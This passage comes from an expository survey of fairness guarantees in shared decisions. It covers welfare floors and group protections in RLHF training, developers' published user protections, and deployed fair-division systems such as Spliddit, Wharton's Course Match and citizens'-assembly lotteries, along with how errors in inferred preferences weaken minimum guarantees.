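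The tree also grows very quickly. Blair and Larson tested the core property on a tree with only 81 complete statements, but two choices at each step over 50 tokens would give about 10¹⁵. They suggest choosing blocks of tokens instead, though the guarantee then holds only relative to the statements that remain. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the blocks may exclude the statements that everyone likes.

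When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. They measure this by perplexity, which is lower when a person's model gives the text a higher probability, and report the highest perplexity in the group. Averaged over three topics, their best search method scored 2.9, compared with 6.4 for choosing the best of four ordinary samples, 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same language model, and 15.7 for the original. The search had an advantage because it was designed to minimise the measure used in the test. It guarantees nothing to any individual, and Blair and Larson recommend using its statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

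## Training a language model under a welfare floor

When a developer trains one language model for all its users, the model's behaviour is a shared decision. Ordinary RLHF makes this decision by pooling the labellers' comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same welfare on average as a much simpler procedure, which draws a labeller at random for each query and gives the answer that person would choose.

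### Pooled training as a random draw

If 80% of the labels on a query favour the first of two answers, fitting the model to them pushes it towards choosing that answer 80% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen labeller would. The model may have too few parameters to match the labels on every query, but the errors cancel out in the totals that determine people's welfare.

The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, that people ask the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that the model gives each answer with the probability its fitted score implies. Developers often break the last assumption, because they train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, with scores r₁ and r₂. If β is the strength of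 the penalty, the best trained model gives the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/β)).

With β = 1, this matches the labellers' frequencies. With β = 0.1, a minority of 20% gets its preferred answer about one time in a million, and a majority of 51% gets its own about 60% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses RLHF with no penalty, where the model always gives the answer that the 51% prefer. The random-labeller result therefore describes a form of RLHF that favours the majority less.

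If labellers always choose consistently and each supplies an equal share of the labels on every query, the procedure is a random dictatorship, which can leave people worse off than a model that answers at random. In the six-decision example, K wins two decisions on average under random dictatorship but would average three if the system tossed a coin for each.

### How a floor becomes extra weight

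As an alternative, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose harm-bounded alignment, which looks for the greatest total welfare among models that keep each person at or above a floor. They summarise a model by its impact, a vector with one number for each feature of an answer:

impact = the average, over queries, of (features of the first answer − features of the second) × (the model's probability of choosing the first − ½).

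A person's welfare is the sum of the numbers in the model's impact, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. A model that chooses at random has an impact of zero, so it gives everyone a welfare of zero. The achievable impacts form a polytope, as do the policies that Alamdari and colleagues studied, and a floor on someone's welfare is a linear constraint on those impacts. A developer can therefore find the best impact by linear programming, then find a model that produces it or comes as close as the developer likes.

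Suppose L and M share a model that chooses whether to give the more detailed answer and whether to give the more cautious one. Each choice has a score from −1 (never) to 1 (always), where 0 means half the time. L values detail at 6 and caution at 2, while M values detail at −3 and caution at 2.

| Aim | Detail | Caution | L's welfare | M's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1 | 1 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
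| Greatest total with nobody below zero | 2/3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the floor, the model gives the more detailed answer five times in six instead of every time. Counting M twice would have a similar effect. The weighted value of detail would then be 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the developer could reduce detail until M breaks even without lowering the weighted total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this link between floors and weights holds in general. Only people whose floors bind can get more than their ordinary weight. A person's extra weight equals the amount the total falls for each point added to their floor, which is 1 for M. To apply such weights in training, the developer must know who supplied each label.

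A floor of zero is always feasible, because a random model meets it, but a higher one may not be. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, one person's welfare is always the negative of the other's, so neither can rise above zero unless the other falls below it. Even a floor of zero can then greatly reduce total welfare. In the six-decision example, siding with G and H every time gives each of them 3 more than coin tosses would and gives K 3 less, for a total gain of 3. A floor of zero for K eliminates this gain. Three people's preferences can also conflict this way without any two being exact opposites. If their preference vectors add up to zero, so do their welfares, and none of them can gain unless another loses.

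A developer can avoid this by setting lower floors. Two options are always feasible. One limits each person's loss to a set share, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained, which doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's numbers. The other guarantees everyone at least what they would expect from a random dictatorship.

### A test on 2,387 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries made more than 200,000 comparisons between language-model answers. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses, reduced each answer to 15 features, and estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices. They then calculated how a model choosing between the recorded answers would affect everyone, without training a language model.

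Some annotators did worse than they would have under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, followed pooled RLHF or imitated a random dictatorship. Floors limited these losses, at least according to the estimated preferences, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this decline without giving a number for it. They prove that if a floor rises in equal steps, each step reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

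Much of the drop in the average outcome came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the dataset left the others better off. A developer who wants a higher average therefore has a reason to leave such people out, and the floor cannot protect anyone whose preferences the developer never collected.

The other three datasets concern choices between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, and groups of people in trolley problems. The next table shows how much total welfare a random dictatorship loses in all four datasets, relative to the greatest possible total. Pooled RLHF approaches a random dictatorship when people choose consistently, so these losses also roughly indicate how much welfare is lost by pooling.

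| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority (percentage points) | Total welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% |

The loss is greater where opinion is more evenly divided. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly valued the same features, but to different degrees. The food group still lost nearly a third of the possible welfare, probably because people who value the same features can disagree when one option is closer and another is poorer.

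### Floors for groups

A developer with a billion users will usually know too little about each one to set individual floors. It can instead group people with similar preferences and protect each group. Much of the later work builds on the method that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed. It looks for the model π that maximises

(the smallest average score that any group gives π) − β × KL(π, π₀),

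where π₀ is the starting model and KL measures how far π has moved from it.

The developer first chooses the number of groups and gives each its own reward model. The developer then assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, and refits each reward model to the choices of its group's members. The developer repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. In each round of training, the developer finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

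Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate people with conflicting preferences. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. The table shows the result for whichever group did worse.

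| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fair comparison. The gains over that column range from 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of about 7 points because the tests used only 50 prompts. The experiments are stronger evidence that pooling can fail a small group than that MaxMin-RLHF helps.

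The method also does not guarantee any particular level of welfare. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, observe that the behaviour of methods like this depends strongly on the welfare function. The Bradley–Terry scores used here have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model can change which group appears to be worst off. A developer could fix this by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. Dividing that gain by the group's best attainable gain, as Han and colleagues do for predictors, would also remove differences of scale.

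### When the protected group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out that MaxMin-RLHF must learn a small group's preferences from very few labels. If that group is also the worst off, the developer trains the model towards a poor estimate of what the group wants.

The solution assumes that groups weigh the same underlying traits differently. For example, everyone may want a correct answer, but some may care more about brevity. The developer learns the traits from everyone's labels and uses each group's own labels to learn how that group weighs them. The training objective stays the same.

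Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures are the minority's average scores. The last row shows the result when the developer knows both groups' true preferences.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
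| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small. On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing traits once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Perhaps the group then had enough labels of its own, and assuming shared traits made the results worse. But MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

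The experimental setup favours the new method, because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the two groups a shared preference and told the developer who belonged to which group. They also state a theorem that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This cannot hold for a group with almost no labels, because only the group's own labels show how it weighs the traits.

### Why a group floor does not protect each member

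Suppose a group has 100 members and a floor of zero. If 90 members gain 1 each and 10 lose 4 each, the group's average gain is 0.5, so the developer has kept the promise even though ten people are much worse off. A group's reward model also pools its members' choices, so the random-labeller result applies within the group too, where someone with unusual preferences can still be in the minority.

Smaller groups reduce this problem, but each has fewer labels, and the developer has to sort people into them correctly. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 people who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Training a separate reward model for each inferred group raised overall accuracy from 47% to 68% and the lowest group accuracy from 40% to 64%. But the inferred groups matched the true ones only moderately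 (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), so some people had a floor based on what a different group wanted.

### Giving each view its share of answers

Kim and colleagues propose a guarantee that does not require sorting people. If a share w of the population likes an answer best, the model should give that answer with probability at least αw. A random dictatorship achieves α = 1, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite, and we cannot tell from pairwise comparisons how many people rank each answer first.

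Head-to-head comparisons between answers give an upper limit on the share of people who rank a given answer first. Those people prefer it to every alternative, so their share cannot exceed the answer's support in the comparison where it does worst. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

For example, suppose 50% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 20% rank them C, B, A. The lowest support each answer gets in a head-to-head comparison is 50% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. These add up to 120%, so the model divides each by 120% and gives the answers with probabilities of about 42%, 42% and 17%. For the groups that rank A and C first, the probability of their favorite answer is about 83% of the group's share of the population. For the group that ranks B first, it is more than the group's share.

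The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M, which is 20% for ten answers.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The rule had an α of 0.49, and its choices beat a random film in 60% of comparisons. RLHF won 78% of comparisons, but its α was 0, meaning it never chose some people's favourite film. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

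| Simulated preferences about | α, proportional rule | α, DPO | Win rate, proportional rule | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour, out of ten | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Level of expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

The rule gave up many wins on colours for a weak guarantee. Some people's favourite still appeared less than a tenth as often as their numbers would justify. The rule gave up very few wins on style, where it also raised α the most. Even α = 1 would not guarantee anyone a minimum level of welfare, because the rule counts only first choices. A group could get its fair share of favourite answers and still find all the others intolerable.

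### A different model for each person

Personalisation can remove the conflict. If the six decisions affected only the person asking, a separate model for each person could give G, H and K six points each.

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could produce good models for everyone even if no company shares its users' aims. In their setup, companies first commit to how their systems will converse. Each user then picks the most helpful system and decides what to do. The key assumption is that each company's interests split into separate parts, one for each user, and that a positively weighted sum of the companies' parts for a given user is close to that user's own interests.

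When companies can tailor their systems, each user gets nearly as much in any equilibrium as they would from a perfectly aligned system that has only the information all the companies share. An equilibrium here means that no company can do better by changing its own system. If a user were getting much less, switching them to the aligned system would raise the weighted sum of the companies' interests, so at least one company would gain by offering it.

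This can fail if each company must offer every user the same system. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two companies and two users, where both users would benefit from the same information. Each company wants a different user to act on it, but cares more about keeping the other user from acting at all. In one equilibrium, neither company reveals anything, and both users get almost nothing. With personalised systems, each company could inform only the user it wants to act, so both users would be informed.

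Personalisation also protects existing users when someone with very different preferences joins the market, whereas a new user can undermine guarantees that depend on shared systems. But the result holds only if users can tell which system serves them best. Collina and colleagues checked their assumption on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Positively weighted sums of the models' utilities approximated the groups' utilities well, although some groups were harder to match. This supports the assumption but does not test whether competition works as predicted.

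The theory also assumes that a user's welfare depends only on their own actions, so it offers no protection to someone harmed by what another user did with their own model's help. For example, people still have to decide together how readily models should explain dangerous chemistry, even if each model suits its user well.

### What developers promise users

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that contain a different kind of minimum protection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, lets businesses that build products on the model restrict what it does for users, but not make it work against them. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model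 Spec commit the company to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and do not let personalisation override the spec's higher-level rules.

These protections are the same for everyone, like Rawls's short list of things that all people need. A developer can honour them without estimating anyone's preferences or comparing one person's gains with another's. But neither document sets a benchmark based on what a particular user wants, so a model could honour every protection and still side against that user on every contested question.

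## Fair-division systems in use

Researchers have designed far more fair-division methods than anyone has put to use. *Fast and Fair* names two that reached the public, Spliddit and Kajibuntan. Kajibuntan is a website that helps couples share household chores. A few universities, towns and civic organisations have adopted others. None of the systems described here guarantees everyone a full maximin share in every case. Most limit how much people can envy one another, or give each person a fair chance in a lottery.

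### Rent and goods on Spliddit

In *Spliddit* (2014), Goldman and Procaccia presented their website as the first to offer provably fair divisions of rent, goods and credit for joint work. The site ran from 2014 to 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024), and had more than 100,000 users by 2018.

To divide rent, each roommate enters a value for every room. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains that each person's values must add up to the total rent. For example, if three people share a flat that costs $1,500 a month, each person's values must add up to $1,500.

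| | Large room | Medium room | Small room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First roommate's values | $850 | $400 | $250 |
| Second roommate's values | $700 | $500 | $300 |
| Third roommate's values | $600 | $450 | $450 |
| Fair prices | $750 | $400 | $350 |

The total value is greatest, at $1,800, when the first roommate takes the large room, the second the medium one and the third the small one. This is $300 more than the rent. The prices in the last row divide this surplus equally, so each person pays $100 less than they said their room was worth. Nobody would prefer another room at its price. For example, the first roommate values the medium room at exactly what it costs, so they would lose their $100 benefit by moving there.

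Spliddit promised every household prices at which no one would prefer another person's room. Such prices always exist if a dollar of rent matters equally to a person whichever room they get. They also guarantee each person a minimum outcome, since nobody pays more than the value they entered for their room. A roommate's values and the prices both add up to the rent, so their average gain (value minus price) across the rooms is zero. Their own room is at least as good a deal as any other, so their gain from it cannot be negative. The guarantee is weaker for someone short of money. If three roommates split a rent of $1,500, a person who can't pay more than $300 for any room has no way to say so, because their three values must still add up to $1,500.

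To divide goods on the website Spliddit, users spread 1,000 points over the items, as *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) describes. According to *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017), Spliddit promised that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once one item was removed from it. The site also promised that no other division would help someone without hurting someone else.

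The first of these promises guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of their maximin share. Each person can divide the goods into n bundles that they value at no less than their maximin share. Removing their envy requires taking away at most n − 1 goods, at most one from each other person, so at least one bundle stays whole. The remaining goods are therefore worth at least the maximin share. The person values their own goods at least as much as what remains of anyone else's, so their own goods are worth at least 1/n of that share.

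With three people, the proved minimum is a third of a maximin share. Dividing goods to maximize Nash welfare meets both of Spliddit's guarantees and usually does much better than this minimum. In simulations by Cookson and colleagues, the person who did worst received 99% of a maximin share on average.

Real cases also tend to be easier than the worst case. Giving each of n people a proportional share can require splitting up to n − 1 items. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) examined 391 cases that Spliddit users had created themselves. About half of two-person cases needed no splitting. Fewer than 20% of three-person cases and 5% of four-person cases needed the maximum number of splits.

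These results apply to small groups. Of the roughly 3,000 cases of dividing goods in *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025), 1,847 had three people and six goods, and only 16 had five people and five goods. The 1,847 figure may be inflated because Spliddit had a demonstration mode that offered visitors a ready-made case to adjust.

### Course seats at Wharton

The best-documented system is Course Match, which has assigned course seats to MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School since autumn 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's design and first year. About 1,700 students choose from up to 350 course sections each semester.

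Students rate as many course sections as they like on a scale of 0 to 100. They can also raise or lower the value of any pair, for instance because two courses complement each other. Each student receives tokens, a currency with no use outside the system. In the system's first year, second-year students had 5,000 tokens plus a random extra of up to 80 to break ties, and first-year students had fewer.

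The software then searches for prices at which every student can have the best schedule they can afford without overfilling any section. It does this in three stages:

- It starts from random prices, raises them for oversubscribed sections, lowers them for undersubscribed ones, and repeats this from many starting points for about 48 hours.
- It raises prices further until no section exceeds its maximum size.
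- It lets students spend up to 10% more than their budget on seats that are still empty.

Wharton's *Course Match User Manual* (2020) describes how the software chose courses for Lisa, a test user with 5,000 tokens. Lisa gave 100 points to a course on the legal aspects of entrepreneurship, 91 and 90 to sections of a negotiation course, and 61 to a course on venture capital. The legal course was fairly cheap, so the software bought it. Lisa's favourite negotiation section cost 4,900 tokens, which would have left only 100 for everything else, so the software bought a much cheaper section that Lisa liked nearly as much. The venture capital course clashed with Lisa's favourite real estate section. The software chose venture capital and a different real estate section because together they were worth more to Lisa than the favourite alone.

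Every student is guaranteed at least the best schedule they can afford at the final prices, judged by their own ratings. If a student prefers the schedule of someone with a nearly equal budget, removing a single course from that schedule is enough to end the envy.

In the first year, this limit still held for second-year students, even though the third stage lets some students outspend others. The most any of them could spend was 110% of 5,080 tokens, or 5,588. Students took at most eight courses, so the most expensive one made up at least an eighth of a schedule's cost. Without that course, even a 5,588-token schedule cost less than 4,900 tokens, which every second-year student could afford.

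The method also comes close to guaranteeing a maximin share. Suppose N students have equal budgets and every seat with a price is sold. The seats then cost at most N budgets in total. If one student divided them into N + 1 schedules, at least one schedule would cost less than one budget, so the student could have bought it. Each student therefore gets at least the maximin share they would have with one more student. At Wharton the guarantee is looser, because a few seats go unsold and first-year students have smaller budgets. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) describes the method as approximating maximin share fairness.

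Prices that fill every section exactly may not exist, but Budish had proved that some prices come close. He measured the error by squaring the number of seats by which each section is over or under capacity and adding the squares. For spring 2014, with 351 courses and schedules of up to eight, the proved limit on this error was 351 × 8 / 2 = 1,404. The search's best results on seven servers had an average error of 103 after the first stage, about one-fourteenth of the limit.

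After all three stages, the best solution left 13 seats unfilled in courses that students wanted. Those seats were worth 0.02% of the value of all seats. Wharton then changed some courses at the last minute and had to run a shorter search. The unfilled seats in the final allocation were worth only 0.07% of the total.

Before Course Match, Wharton used an auction in which students bid tokens for seats. The table compares how students fared in the auction's last year and in the first year of Course Match. The Gini index here measures how unequal students' schedules were in total price.

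| | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses (autumn) | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with three or more of them (autumn) | 5% | 0% |
| Gini index among second-years (autumn) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gini index among second-years (spring) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the system allowed a fair allocation | 28% | 65% |

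The improvement is large, but it is measured across different years, with partly different students and courses. The Gini index is also a rough measure, because a low-priced schedule may be what a student wanted. A 2011 test gives some further support, as the 132 students who built schedules under both systems were more satisfied and less envious with Course Match. None of these figures measures how the worst-off student did relative to their own benchmark, which is what a guarantee concerns. The figures also depend on students reporting their preferences accurately.

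Wharton still uses the system. Its *Course Match* page lists 13 August 2026 as the deadline for autumn preferences and 18 August as the release date for schedules. According to the *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026), the base budget is again 5,000 tokens, but students who complete a survey receive 500 more. The bonus helps Wharton collect opinions, but it gives students who skip the survey a weaker claim to seats. Several other business schools have replaced bidding with the same basic method, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024).

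### A classroom lottery that never started

California law requires school districts to share their buildings fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. In 2014, an official from one of the state's largest districts read about Spliddit and asked its researchers for a way to allocate unused classrooms. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah designed a lottery to do this in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (2018).

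Each charter school states how many classrooms it needs and which sites it would accept. The schools had always refused to split their classes between sites, so each one gets either everything it needs at one site or nothing. The lottery applies leximin to the schools' chances of getting a place. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that each of n schools has at least a 1/n chance, that no school would prefer another's chances to its own, and that no group of schools can all gain by misreporting.

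Giving every school a fair chance can leave classrooms empty. Suppose one site has 18 free classrooms, one school needs all 18, and nine others need 10 each. Only one school fits at a time, so a fair lottery gives each a one-in-ten chance. The lottery fills 10.8 classrooms on average, or 60% of the site.

Kurokawa and colleagues prove that the lottery always fills, on average, at least a quarter as many classrooms as any allocation could. They conjecture that the true minimum is half. In simulations based on the district's data, with between 5 and 300 schools, the average was at least 98%. The simulated districts had 5 to 20 sites for every charter school, so schools probably competed much less than in the 18-classroom example.

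The district asked charter schools to state their preferences in the new form in January 2015 but ended the project that April, so the 98% figure comes only from simulations. The researchers never learned why the project ended. They found that describing the method as a "lottery" made it easier to understand, but also provoked legal objections and made it harder to win support for the method, despite its proved guarantee.

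### Seats in an assembly and money for a city

Citizens' assemblies bring together members of the public, chosen partly by lot, to advise on a political question. Climate Assembly UK had 110 seats and 1,727 volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. An equal lottery would have given each volunteer a 6.4% chance of selection. But the organisers wanted the assembly to match the population on seven criteria, and reserved 88 seats for people from urban areas and 22 for people from rural ones. If 1,500 of the volunteers had been urban and 227 rural, for example, their average chances would have been 5.9% and 9.7%. With seven criteria, a person whose combination of traits did not help fill the quotas could have had almost no chance.

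An algorithm by Procaccia and others selects assembly members from a pool of volunteers. It looks for a lottery over whole panels that meet the quotas, keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. One version provably makes the smallest chance as large as it can be, but nobody knows how large that is until people have volunteered. Harvard SEAS's *Can AI make democracy fairer* reports that organisations in countries including Denmark, Germany and the United States have used the algorithm to select more than 40 assemblies, and that it is free to use on a website called Panelot. Volunteers only have to say that they are willing to serve. The guarantee covers their chance of a seat, not what the assembly later recommends.

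The Method of Equal Shares is a way for voters to choose which public projects a city should fund. Voters can approve projects or give them points, as *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes. The method divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

Suppose a city has €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €20,000 each. Of its 1,000 voters, 700 support five projects in the north and 300 support one in the south. If the city chose the projects with the most votes, it would spend the whole budget in the north. Equal Shares instead gives each voter control of €100. The 700 northern voters then have €70,000, enough for three of their projects, and the 300 southern voters have €30,000, enough for theirs. The city needs another rule for spending the remaining €20,000.

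The method keeps funding projects as long as a group's unspent shares could pay for one that all its members support. This protects groups large enough to pay for a project together, but one voter with €100 cannot fund any of these projects alone. Wikipedia's *Participatory budgeting by country* lists Wieliczka, a Polish town of about 26,000 people, as using the method in 2023.

### A food-rescue service that learned from choices

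The systems described so far all rely on what people say they want. *WeBuildAI* tried a different approach for a service that transports donated food to organisations that need it. People involved in the service helped build computer models of their own views, partly by choosing between possible recipients. When a donation arrived, the models voted on who should receive it.

This approach lets people take part in many decisions without answering a question about each one. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the project made the procedure fairer. However, their confidence does not establish how often the models would make the same choices they would.

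Each participant had a model that voted for them but no guaranteed minimum outcome, so under most voting rules a permanent minority could lose every decision. A developer could add a guaranteed minimum, but would have to base it on the models' estimates of what people want.

### How a general-purpose assistant differs

A guarantee was much easier to keep in Course Match and Spliddit because the people who could claim a share were known before the division began. Wharton has a list of its students, and roommates know who lives in the flat. The developer of an AI assistant doesn't know who will use it next year, and the assistant's answers can also affect people who never use it.

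The options were also fixed and few enough for people to consider. Spliddit's users usually had about six goods to value. Wharton's students chose from hundreds of sections but only needed to rate those they might take. They could preview the schedules their ratings ranked highest, then change the ratings if the order looked wrong. An assistant's users can't list the situations it will face, let alone rate every way it might respond, so developers mostly have to infer users' preferences.

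People using these systems could also challenge or ignore a bad result. After Course Match releases schedules, students have two days to request changes, and Wharton processes the requests in random order within each class year. Students can join waiting lists after that. Spliddit only proposed a division, so roommates who disliked it could ignore it. Someone who dislikes an AI assistant's answer can rephrase the question or switch to another product. But they usually can't show that the model's general behaviour puts them below a promised minimum, because nobody has calculated that minimum for them.

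The most important difference is that these systems mostly hand out separate things, whereas a model's behaviour is a shared decision. Equal Shares is the only system here that guarantees something about a shared decision, and its guarantee applies to groups. It needs a budget that can be split equally among voters, and nobody has found an obvious equivalent for a model's behaviour.

Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle. The spring 2014 run of Course Match solved 4.5 billion small optimisation problems on seven rented servers. Budish and colleagues estimate that a university with 60,000 students would need about 20 times as much computing time, assuming its prices are no harder to find, and they consider this feasible.

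An assistant can still meet most of these conditions when its task is narrow. Budish and colleagues suggest workforce scheduling as another use for their method. An assistant that assigns shifts to 30 nurses could ask each nurse to rate the shifts, show them the likely results, run a method with a proven guarantee, and let them request changes.

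## What inferred preferences do to a guarantee

A developer who infers what people want can check a guarantee only against those inferences. If the inferences are wrong, the check can pass for everyone even though someone is below their guaranteed minimum. How far below depends on the kind of error and on the benchmark.

### When errors stay in proportion

Suppose an allocator estimates every item value to within 20%, so that an item worth 10 to someone gets an estimate between 8 and 12. In general, let δ be the largest proportional error. The allocator then finds a division that gives each person at least a fraction α of their maximin share according to the estimates. With additive valuations, there is a limit to how much anyone can lose:

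- In the division that defines a person's true maximin share, every bundle has an estimated value of at least 1 − δ times its true value. The estimated share is therefore at least 1 − δ times the true share.
- The bundle the person receives has an estimated value of at least α times the estimated share.
- The estimates exaggerate that bundle's value by a factor of at most 1 + δ.

Putting these together,

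true value received ≥ α × (1 − δ) / (1 + δ) × true maximin share.

Huang and Zhou's algorithm guarantees a fraction α = 7/9. If errors are at most 20% (δ = 0.2), the person then gets at least 52% of their true share. If errors are at most 5%, they get at least 70%.

Errors in estimating someone's values affect the guarantee only when they are uneven across goods. If the allocator overestimates all of the values tenfold, the benchmark and the value of every bundle grow by the same factor, so the person still gets the same fraction of the benchmark. But suppose two people share four goods, which one of them values at 10, 10, 15 and 15, and the allocator estimates all four at 12. The estimated maximin share is 24, and the two goods worth 10 seem to provide it. Those goods are actually worth 20 in total and the true share is 25, so this person gets only 80% of it. The formula guarantees 67% when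 α is 1, and cases with many people and many small goods can come close to that.

The protection disappears if the allocator fails to detect that a person values an item at all. Suppose one of two people values a medicine at 10, a phone at 10 and nothing else. Their maximin share is 10, because they could put the medicine in one bundle and the phone in the other. If the allocator estimates the medicine's value to them at zero, they appear to value only the phone, and their estimated maximin share is zero. The allocator can then give them nothing and still appear to have met the guarantee.

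Floors on shared decisions are more sensitive to errors in the estimates, because gains and losses can cancel. In the earlier example of L and M, who share a model, M's estimated values were −3 for detail and 2 for caution. With a floor of zero, the model gave the more detailed answer five times in six, so M would lose 2 from the detail and gain 2 from the caution. If M's true values are −3.6 and 1.6, both within 20% of the estimates, M loses 2.4 and gains only 1.6, which puts M below the floor. No proportional limit covers this loss, because any fraction of zero is zero.

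### What choices do not reveal

More data can shrink these errors, but a developer can't learn some facts from any number of observed choices, including how much a person cares compared with other people. Alamdari and colleagues point out that if a set of rewards explains someone's actions, doubling them all explains those actions equally well. Yet doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the greatest total reward across everyone.

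The Bradley–Terry model produces larger gaps between scores for people who choose more consistently. These gaps may not supply the missing scale, because a more consistent person may simply be reading more carefully.

Choices between answers also don't determine the zero point of each person's scores. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider several types of user, each with their own scores. They ask which ways of combining the scores rank answers the same way under every set of scores that fits the choices. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do, which rules out maximising the lowest score or the product of the scores. However, the proof covers only rules that rate an answer using each type's score for that answer alone. A developer who names a default answer can subtract each type's score for it, which cancels the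 unknown zero point, and so can still set a floor on gains over the default.

Pooling everyone's choices hides much more. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of users mildly prefer an option, with a utility gap of 1, and the other 30% strongly oppose it. If their gap is −10, the option's average utility is −2.3, but it still wins 51% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model favours it. Changing the −10 to −1,000 would leave the 51% almost unchanged, because these users already reject the option nearly every time. The pooled data therefore don't show the size of these users' loss, which a floor depends on.

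Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and use β to measure how closely people's choices follow them. If each user makes one comparison, then for every training method there are cases in which the best possible average exceeds the achieved one by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

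When β is 5, people choose their best option over their worst 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average, however many users take part. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a model that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons, matches this bound. For ordinary RLHF, the worst-case factor is at least about twice as large when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its starting point.

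These results are about averages, and a minimum is even harder to infer. As the opening section explained, anonymous choices can look the same whether people are indifferent or bitterly divided, so they cannot show whether each person receives the guaranteed minimum.

An extra assumption can recover some of the missing information. *The Sign Estimator* proves that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. A developer can then use anonymous votes to rank answers by average utility. In a test on simulated people, a method based on this idea reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%, even without symmetry. But the symmetry assumption excludes cases where a small group strongly opposes what most people mildly like, and that group most needs a guaranteed minimum.

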